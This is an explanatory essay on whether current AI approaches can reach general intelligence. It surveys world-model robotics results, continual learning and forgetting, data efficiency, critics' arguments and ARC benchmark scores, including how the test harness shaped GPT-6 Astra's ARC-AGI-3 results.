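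Meta has since tested whether larger world models plan better. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They fitted this curve to the prediction error L of the smaller models:

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute, E is the error that remains however large C gets, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The curve predicted the errors of the two largest models well. Skills in simulation also appeared in a regular order. Models could reach a position at around 10^20 operations, get around an obstacle from about 10^21, and push an object towards a target only at around 10^22.

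The table compares pick-and-place results from the three studies. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which is a model trained on images and text and then extended to output robot movements.

| Study | System | Goal given as | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Three images | Cup 80%, box 65% |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | V-JEPA 2 planner | One image | Cup 0%, box 0% |
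| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | The same with two levels | One image | Cup 70%, box 60% |
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | π0.5 | Text | Cup 68%, box 36% |
| Zholus and colleagues | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One image | 27% |
| Zholus and colleagues | π0.5 | Text | 53% |

The studies' set-ups differ too much to rank the systems, but none of them could do the job unsupervised in a warehouse. RoboJEPA was better at simpler tasks, grasping an object in 67% of trials and lifting it in 50%.

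RoboJEPA's largest training run used about 10^23 operations, some 5,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Supporters can fairly say that nobody has yet tried the idea with comparable compute. But Zholus and colleagues found that their models were already close to the best performance possible with their data. They expect further progress to depend less on model size than on new robot recordings, which are much harder to collect than text.

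### What AMI Labs has shown so far

*H-JEPA* extends the two-level idea so that each level has its own abstract description of the scene. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The lowest level tracks the robot's legs, while the highest keeps little more than its position in the maze, which is what matters for choosing a route. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, and planning took less computation. But adding a third level made performance worse when the task was to push a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. Their only test on real recordings compared the planned movements with those a human operator had made.

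Other recent work extends these planners in simulation. *WA-JEPA* (2026) raised average success on three long tasks by 26 percentage points over an earlier small model. *FF-JEPA* (2026) removes the need for a goal image, though its preliminary experiments cover only the block-pushing task.

Good prediction does not guarantee good planning. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) describes a small JEPA built from scratch and trained on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the next five steps better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to nearby targets. When the target was distant, it could not reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. This was one person's project, but the failure resembles the one the Meta researchers found with their robot arm.

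AMI's plans go beyond robots. It is working with the healthcare company Nabla to simulate the complexity of busy clinical settings, according to VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world*. But co-founder Michael Rabbat has said AMI is still doing research and has disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

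### World models that generate what they predict

Google DeepMind's Genie models instead generate the scene itself, frame by frame, as a user or an AI agent moves through it. The first, from 2024, learned from unlabelled videos of two-dimensional games, and later versions produce three-dimensional worlds. World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, sells a related model called Marble, which turns a description or image into a three-dimensional place to explore. It could be used in games, visual effects and robotics.

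Generated worlds have two advantages over a JEPA's embeddings. People can look at them and spot mistakes, and other AI systems can train inside them. This Week in Robotic Learning's *The General Purpose World Model Labs* argues that generated worlds matter to robotics mainly as a source of cheap and plentiful data. But a robot trained in a world with slightly wrong friction may learn the wrong grip, and people can't see that kind of error when the world looks convincing.

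At the ICML conference in July 2026, AMI's Pascale Fung claimed that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The best direct evidence comes from Assran and colleagues, who compared their own JEPA model, V-JEPA 2, with Nvidia's video generator, Cosmos. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task. But the researchers had adapted Cosmos for robots themselves, and knew of no earlier attempt to use it this way.

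A video model can also control a robot without searching through imagined futures. In September 2026, Runway, which makes AI video tools, released Praxis-1, a model that learns from ordinary video before developers adapt it to a particular robot. Runway's co-chief executive Germanidis argues in *Runway*, an essay for a newsletter the company sponsors, that video is practically unlimited while robot data is scarce. LeCun starts from the same observation, but the two disagree about whether a model needs to predict pixels to learn from them.

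### What language models already know about the world

The best reply to LeCun is that language models build partial world models of their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) by training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read which pieces stood where from the network's internal values. When they changed those values to flip a piece, the model's next moves changed to fit the new board, so the model was using that information. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal values of Meta's Llama 2.

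These internal models can be badly wrong even when the output looks right. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on directions from taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist, and it failed much more often when the researchers forced detours. Othello boards and street maps are also far simpler than physical interactions such as a hand holding a wet glass.

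Edward Chang of Stanford University accepts LeCun's diagnosis but not his proposed remedy, a world model. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that language models already store the patterns that intelligence needs, but lack a layer above them to select patterns, check conclusions and keep track of commitments. He points out that a child can learn the word "cat" from four photographs because the child has already spent years looking at things. He thinks a world model would add more patterns but no way to choose among them. Like Liao and colleagues' teams of specialised agents, his proposal would extend the current paradigm. However, his evidence comes from tests of causal judgement in text, from which we can infer little about physical skill.

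Companies can combine language and video. Today's leading models already train on images as well as text, and Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model and got leading results for its size on questions about videos. If language models can include a world model, LeCun could be right about what they lack even if they are not a dead end.

### The test that robots provide

Agüera y Arcas claims that mastering language opens the way to other abilities, which suggests that a language-based model should need little physical experience to learn a manual skill. π0.5 gives this some support. When given a text instruction, it succeeded at moving a cup about as often as the best world-model planner did when given an image. But π0.5 was trained on far more robot data. The planner's developers estimate that they used about one seventy-seventh as much.

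π0.5 also failed in a way that few people would. In the tests by Zholus and colleagues, it completed 53% of pick-and-place trials but none of those that asked it only to lift an object, although picking something up and putting it elsewhere involves lifting it. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its robot training data. If so, whatever the model had learned about lifting from text did not reach the arm. The world models avoided this problem because they take no instructions in words, which is a serious limitation for a household robot.

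How much this affects AGI timelines depends on the definition of AGI. Brockman's definition is limited to work at a computer, so failures with cups and boxes matter little for it. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the companies also need general-purpose manipulation of objects, which both language-based robots and world models have shown only in tests.

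## Can a system whose weights are fixed after training be general?

A system with fixed weights can be general in principle. A computer's processor never changes, yet it can run any program because everything that varies is in its memory. A language model with fixed weights can likewise act on whatever is in its input, including notes on what it learned yesterday. In practice, the limit is how much of what a person learns on the job such notes can hold. They work well for facts and instructions, but much less well for skills that nobody can put into words. Training a model continually would avoid that limit, but so far it has worked only in small experiments.

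### Three places to keep what a model learns

When a user corrects a chatbot, the correction goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at once, but the weights don't change. The model computes a set of numbers for each token in the window and stores them in a key-value cache, which it uses to generate text. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares this cache to working memory, and the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

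In his October 2025 interview with Karpathy, *AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared how much a model can store per token in its weights and in its context. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the weights of its 70-billion-parameter version have room for about 0.07 bits per training token. The cache that holds its context stores 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a book chapter far better with the chapter in its context than from training alone.

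At 320 kilobytes per token, the cache for a million tokens takes up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. An employee who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 10 million tokens in a working year, which would need 3.2 terabytes. Newer designs compress the cache, but companies still can't cheaply keep a year of experience in context.

| Where the learning is kept | How it gets there | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
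|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the session | Until the session ends or the scaffold shortens it | Limited in size, and costly when long |
| External memory | The model or scaffold saves notes and retrieves them later | Until someone deletes it | Holds only what someone wrote down and a search can find |
| Weights | Further training | Until later training overwrites it | Can damage earlier skills |

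A model can learn from its context even though its weights stay fixed. Karpathy describes research in which a network was given pairs of numbers that lay on a line, and it worked out the line and predicted the next value. The researchers found signs that the network did this with something like gradient descent, the procedure that engineers use to train weights. Pretraining can therefore produce a model with its own learning method.

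### Why further training erases old skills

The obvious way to make learning last is to keep training the model on its work, but training on a new skill can damage an old one. Suppose a network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). Engineers then train it only to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Training raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the error. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

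Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, so the network could have learned both skills. But training on the new example didn't change w₂. Researchers call this loss of an earlier skill catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents it here, and companies do the same at a much larger scale when they train a new model. That is slow and expensive, and they have to guess which of the model's thousands of abilities need protecting.

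A cheaper method penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier skills. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2017, in which training minimises

L = L_new + λ · Σ F_i · (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the old value of each weight, F_i estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight network, the penalty stops w₁ somewhere between 1 and 3, so the network only partly learns the new skill, partly forgets the old one, and never finds the weights that would work for both.

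Forgetting also affects language models that write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for turning a passage into notes that were useful to train on. After training on its notes, the model correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as it trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got worse.

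Companies have other reasons not to change a released model's weights. Millions of people share the same weights, so a change that suits one user reaches everyone, as does a change taught by a malicious user. Safety test results also apply only to the weights tested.

### How much less data people need

Forgetting would matter less if models could learn a new job from a few examples, as people often do. A person who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million words, or 150 million tokens, by the age of 20. Llama 3 trained on 100,000 times as many tokens, and Grok 4 on about 270,000 times as many if xAI followed Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. A keen reader might double the human total, which would only halve these ratios.

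The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models learn dozens of languages and more law and chemistry than any one person does. People also learn from more than words. At the earlier rate of 2 megabytes a second, a 20-year-old's eyes have delivered about 8 × 10^14 bytes, or 14 times as much raw data as Llama 3's text. But people born blind also learn to speak and reason, so sight cannot explain most of the gap.

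Evolution is a better candidate. Karpathy points out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how, and he calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" that gives models a starting point. Patel replies that the human genome is about three gigabytes, far too small to specify every connection in the brain. By comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes. Patel thinks evolution mainly gave people a good way of learning, rather than knowledge.

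Ilya Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that evolution may well explain human vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But it can't have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming. Since people also learn these quickly and reliably, he concludes that they "might just have better machine learning, period".

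People may also need less computation than AI models to learn. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the brain's lifetime total at about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Sutskever cautions that neurons may compute more than we think. If Greenblatt's figure is roughly right, the gap is due to the learning method rather than a shortage of computers.

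### Is learning human-like thought mathematically impossible?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that no better method will close the gap. They imagine an engineer who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and may use any learning method. The engineer must find a program of limited size that picks suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They prove that no method can always do this in a feasible time, unless a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept turns out to be false.

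"Feasible" here means the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes n³ steps on a problem of size n needs a million steps when n is 100, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

The proof depends on allowing every possible relation between situations and behaviour in the examples, including ones as scrambled as a good cipher, which no one could learn from examples. Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He argues that to repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that this behaviour is hard to learn, and account for the kinds of pattern that a given learning system picks up most easily.

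Guerzhoy is right because, like the no-free-lunch theorem, the proof rules out a method that can learn anything, and AGI does not require one. Human behaviour is highly structured, and language models already predict human writing far better than chance. The proof does not settle whether learning the rest would take little computation.

### Sutton and Silver want machines to learn from experience

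Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models go wrong long before release because they learn by imitating people. He told Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025) that they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen when they act. He also argued that they have no goal in the world, so nothing in an ordinary conversation shows them what they should have said.

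That describes pretraining well, but companies now also reward models for solving problems. Patel objected that a model good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely has the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas the consequences of actions in the real world have to be learned from experience. Coding agents fall between the two, since in training they act, observe what breaks and are rewarded for success. Sutton's complaint applies to them only in that this learning stops at release.

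His other argument, which is harder to answer, rests on what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is always far more complex than any mind or simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out how such flight works before they could make useful synthetic data for it. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't have to wait for that work. It could also keep adapting as its motors wore out, which no designer could have simulated exactly.

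This is a good argument for learning after release, but not for starting without human data. Sutton accepts that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn more. He objects on the historical grounds that researchers who start with human knowledge have always become attached to it, and that methods that scale better have then overtaken them. He also expects future robots to begin with a copy of what earlier robots knew, but he gives no technical reason why the first thing they copy couldn't be a language model.

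Sutton still considers large language models a "dead end", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, which reports that he lectured at MIT in May on his own route to superintelligence. He and Javed have since founded Oak Lab in Toronto. Its long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes the design Sutton presented that year, in which every part of the system would learn continually. Each weight would have its own learning rate, which the system would also adjust from experience.

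Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his group's continual backpropagation algorithm, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. But the group's best-known results, published in *Nature* in 2024, concern a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. With standard training, a network that learned 2,000 image-sorting tasks in turn scored 89% on early tasks but only 77% on the last. Resetting units fixed this problem, but that doesn't show that a network can also keep its old skills.

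David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, has the best results for learning from experience. He led the work on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that in 2017 reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But board games have exact rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner, and most jobs have none of these.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will become superhuman by learning "predominantly from experience", which allows for some initial training on human data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated around a hundred million more, with a program checking each step. Outside games and mathematics, learning mainly from experience has not yet been shown to reach human level.

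### Sutskever thinks models generalise too poorly

Sutskever is less hostile to language models than Sutton, but he thinks they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that companies make this worse, perhaps inadvertently, by designing training around the tests they want their models to do well on. That would explain why a model can do well on a hard exam but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

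Part of Sutskever's remedy is a better value function, which estimates how well a task is going partway through. A learner driver can tell at once that a turn went badly, whereas a model trained only on final results gets no feedback until the end. Sutskever thinks a value function would make training more efficient, but that anything done with one could also be done without it, more slowly. He regards poor generalisation as the deeper problem. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them publicly, so outsiders cannot assess them.

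He also thinks the usual idea of AGI sets the wrong target. People lack most of the knowledge such a system would need and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by November 2025. Patel noted that OpenAI reportedly spent more than that each year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that big companies divide their computing among many projects and that new ideas rarely need the largest machines. The researchers who invented the transformer used no more than 64 graphics processors for any one experiment. In the same interview, Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. A year later, OpenAI published its loss figures, which show that pretraining was still improving.

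### Patel thinks models can't learn on the job

Patel (2025) bases his case on trying to use language models in his own business. In June 2025, he rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors also started with flaws, but they improved by noticing small things for themselves. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until the first mistake, sending the student away, and giving written advice to the next one.

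He found that a model does improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs, it began to suggest good ones. But it lost what it had learned when the session ended, and summaries helped less than he had hoped. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the session summary didn't include the reason for it.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December, companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel (2025) argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such things by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

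But automated researchers like those OpenAI plans might find the missing learning method. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, made a similar argument in reply to Patel and estimated a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. Patel's view is also much closer to the companies' than Sutton's is. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision, according to a transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

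### Karpathy has changed his mind about agents

Of these five critics, Karpathy has changed his position the most. In October 2025 he told Patel that agents "just don't work" and that making them as useful as a human intern would take about ten years. His reasons included their lack of continual learning, too little intelligence and poor computer use. He based the estimate on intuition from 15 years in the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was far too long for useful agents but less strange as a forecast for full AGI.

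Within weeks, Karpathy went from writing 80% of his code by hand to leaving 80% of it to agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence in December 2025. He still found that they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

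This weakens one of his reasons for the old AGI date, though it doesn't give a new one. The agents that convinced him still had fixed weights. For programming at least, better models and the ability to work on a task for longer were enough to make agents useful without continual learning.

### Models that update themselves as they run

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it reads, by training it to predict the text so far. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) tested this on models with 3 billion parameters. As the context grew, they continued to predict text as well as an ordinary transformer, and at 128,000 tokens they ran 2.7 times faster. They were much worse at finding a specific detail in a long document, because they had compressed the text instead of storing all of it. The weight changes also apply only to the current text, so the method makes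 long contexts more efficient to process but does not yet let a model learn a job.

Google's Nested Learning is meant to fill the gap between a context that changes with every token and weights that never change. Behrouz and colleagues (2025) built a model called Hope, in which some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. The fast blocks can follow the current conversation, while the slow ones change too little for one conversation to overwrite them. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer of the same size and scored slightly higher on common-sense questions than Titans, an earlier Google design. Lasting learning in the weights has been shown only in tests, and these were short experiments with small models. They don't show whether Hope could work for a year and remember what it had learned.

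Some products already use memory files. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that letting Claude keep notes, while its scaffold cleared old material from the context, raised its score on an internal test of long searches by 39%. The test measured how well Claude keeps track of one long task, so it gives little evidence about whether a system can get better at a job over several months.

### Would notes and frequent retraining be enough?

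The companies may not need a model that learns as people do. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which developers train a model further every week, and later every day, on data from its own work. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt accepts that current models learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but he considers both differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thinks most useful tasks are limited by something other than learning on the job.

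Running many copies of a model can partly make up for slow learning. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn bookkeeping. If a million copies pool their experience, each has to contribute only a thousandth of the practice one person would need. Patel expects diminishing returns. He thinks each of the first thousand copies would learn a great deal, but doubts that the millionth would see anything important the others had missed. Still, a thousand copies might be enough to learn a common occupation.

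Pooling works only for knowledge that many workplaces share. Patel's video editor has to learn what Patel likes, and only he can teach it that. If he gives 500 corrections in six months, a model that needs 500,000 will never get enough, however many copies are running elsewhere. It would have to either infer his taste from a few examples, which is where Sutskever thinks models are weakest, or keep all 500 corrections in its notes and apply the right ones each time. Greenblatt thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's particular problem, but that nobody has yet made this easy to use.

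A fair test would put an agent and a new employee in the same job for six months and count how often each needed correcting in the first month and in the last. If the agent's error rate fell as fast as the employee's, it would hardly matter whether the improvement was stored in its weights or in a file.

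## Can current models solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Current models can solve some problems unlike those they were trained on. In 2026, one model learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people typically need, and others produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. But almost all of this evidence comes from settings with exact rules, so we can infer much less about how models handle new situations elsewhere.

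### The claim that models only recombine

François Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have long argued that neural networks perform well on problems similar to their training data but poorly on problems unlike it. Chollet thinks a language model stores a vast number of small procedures learned in training and answers by retrieving and blending them. On this view, it can handle a familiar kind of task with new details, but not a task that needs a procedure it never stored.

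In the late 1990s, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers but used only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave a network the odd number 1111, it answered 1110. A person would see that the rule is to copy the input. The network had learned each digit separately, and in training the correct last digit had always been 0.

Marcus proposes a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit rules and variables, so that a rule such as "copy x" works for every x. Chollet favours program search, in which a computer looks for a short program that explains a set of examples. In 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to develop a version guided by neural networks.

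### Two Apple experiments

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known test of this fragility. They turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, as they would if they had partly memorised the originals. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95% will often score two points higher or lower. The new numbers also tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

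That reply does not address the second half of the experiment, in which the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by about 32 points for GPT-4o and about 17 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so longer reasoning seemed to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

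Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to reason less as they neared that size, and giving them the algorithm made little difference.

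In a reply that he began as a joke, Alex Lawsen pointed out two flaws in Apple's tests. Listing the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes over 300,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens per move, but the models had a limit of 64,000. Apple's puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three. These have no solution, but Apple still counted them as failures by the models. When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the Hanoi moves instead of the moves themselves, they could write it.

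The output limit doesn't explain every failure, because the models also failed with ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens. Occasional mistakes explain some of the remaining failures, since a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete all 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reduced such mistakes by using separate model calls for each move and choosing among the repeated answers by vote. Their system solved a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They had supplied the strategy, though, so they showed that models can follow a rule reliably but didn't test whether models can discover one.

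One of Apple's results is harder to explain away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a common textbook puzzle, but no more than about five in a river-crossing puzzle that needs only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had rarely seen river-crossing puzzles of that size in training. If so, its failure is what Chollet and Marcus would predict.

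### How program search solves a grid puzzle

All of those models are now obsolete. Chollet's ARC tests give a better picture of what has changed, because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, has scored successive generations of models. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret, so memorising the public ones would not be enough.

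Suppose that in the first example a red square in the top left corner becomes a blue square in the top right. A search program might start with three operations: flip the grid left to right, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, and recolour red as blue.

1. It tries each operation alone. Flipping puts the square in the right place but leaves it red, and recolouring makes it blue but leaves it where it was.
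2. It tries combinations of two. Flipping and recolouring works, and so does rotating and recolouring.
3. It checks both on the second example, in which a red square in the bottom left becomes a blue one in the bottom right. Rotation would move the square to the top left, so only flipping and recolouring survives.
4. It runs the surviving program on the new grid.

Two examples were enough to find the program, which will work on a grid of any size. But longer programs are much harder to find, because the number of combinations grows with each step. With 50 operations, there are 2,500 two-step programs and 39 trillion eight-step ones, which would take 15 months to try at a million a second. The argument for combining program search with a neural network is that if the network could narrow each step to five likely operations, the eight-step search would take less than half a second.

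A hand-built search program won the first ARC competition in 2020 by solving about 20% of the puzzles. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o alone solved around 5% of such puzzles.

### The ARC scores since 2019

| Test | Task | People | AI at or near launch | Later AI |
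|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer one rule from a few grids | About 64% on average on one public set | GPT-3: 0% | GPT-5.2 Pro: 90.5% (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Same format, with several interacting rules | 60% on average; at least two people solved each puzzle | Under 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | People can solve every game | About 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

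The first big jump came in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on most of the public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were new. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but noted that it still failed some very easy puzzles.

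Models then went from under 5% to over 80% on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that models fail whenever the rule is new. A weaker version could still be true, because the format was public and companies could train on any number of similar puzzles. A model trained on a million grid puzzles may have learned nearly every rule anyone is likely to invent.

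### Tiny models that refine their answers

Two very small models seemed to show that puzzles like these need a new architecture more than scale. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has only 27 million parameters and does not use language. Its brain-inspired design has one part that updates quickly and another that updates slowly, and it improves its answer over several rounds. ARC Prize measured its score on ARC-AGI-1 at 32%, higher than the scores of many models thousands of times larger.

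ARC Prize then tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them. Replacing the brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about five points, while a single extra round of refinement added 13. Most of the performance came from training on the example pairs of the test puzzles themselves, rather than from learning to solve puzzles in general. When trained on those pairs alone, the model still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when it also trained on other puzzles.

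Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), also from 2025, drops the hierarchy. It uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, and she reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In her tests on hard Sudokus, two layers scored 87% and four scored 80%, probably because a larger network memorises its few training examples. When she trained the model on only the last step of each round of refinement, its Sudoku score fell to 57%.

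TRM receives a label that identifies the puzzle it is working on. Roye-Azar and colleagues found in December 2025 that it solved nothing when the label was wrong or blank, so it can't solve puzzles that were not in its training. Neither HRM nor TRM is an alternative route to general problem-solving, though repeatedly refining an answer is a useful technique, and reasoning models do something similar in words.

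### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 replaced grids with turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it uses, so blind trial and error scores poorly. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

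ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two scores the model received when OpenAI launched it in September 2026. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher score cost $18,817 and the lower one $26,098.

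The harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 percentage points above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

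Much of the press then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a steep rise. The makers of the agent toolkit Strands Agents say that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with their own harness. Although this is a vendor's figure for its own product, it suggests that the Standard harness limited Opus 5 as well as Astra.

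The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar rules, because the Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and a human player doesn't forget every thought after each move. The 62.7% score also depends on how well Astra judges which of its discoveries are worth writing down. Patel found the same weakness in Claude Code's session summaries. ARC Prize will report both scores, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too.

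Astra also did well on the measure closest to Chollet's definition of intelligence. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. But Chollet's definition also takes prior experience into account, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many similar games Astra's training data included.

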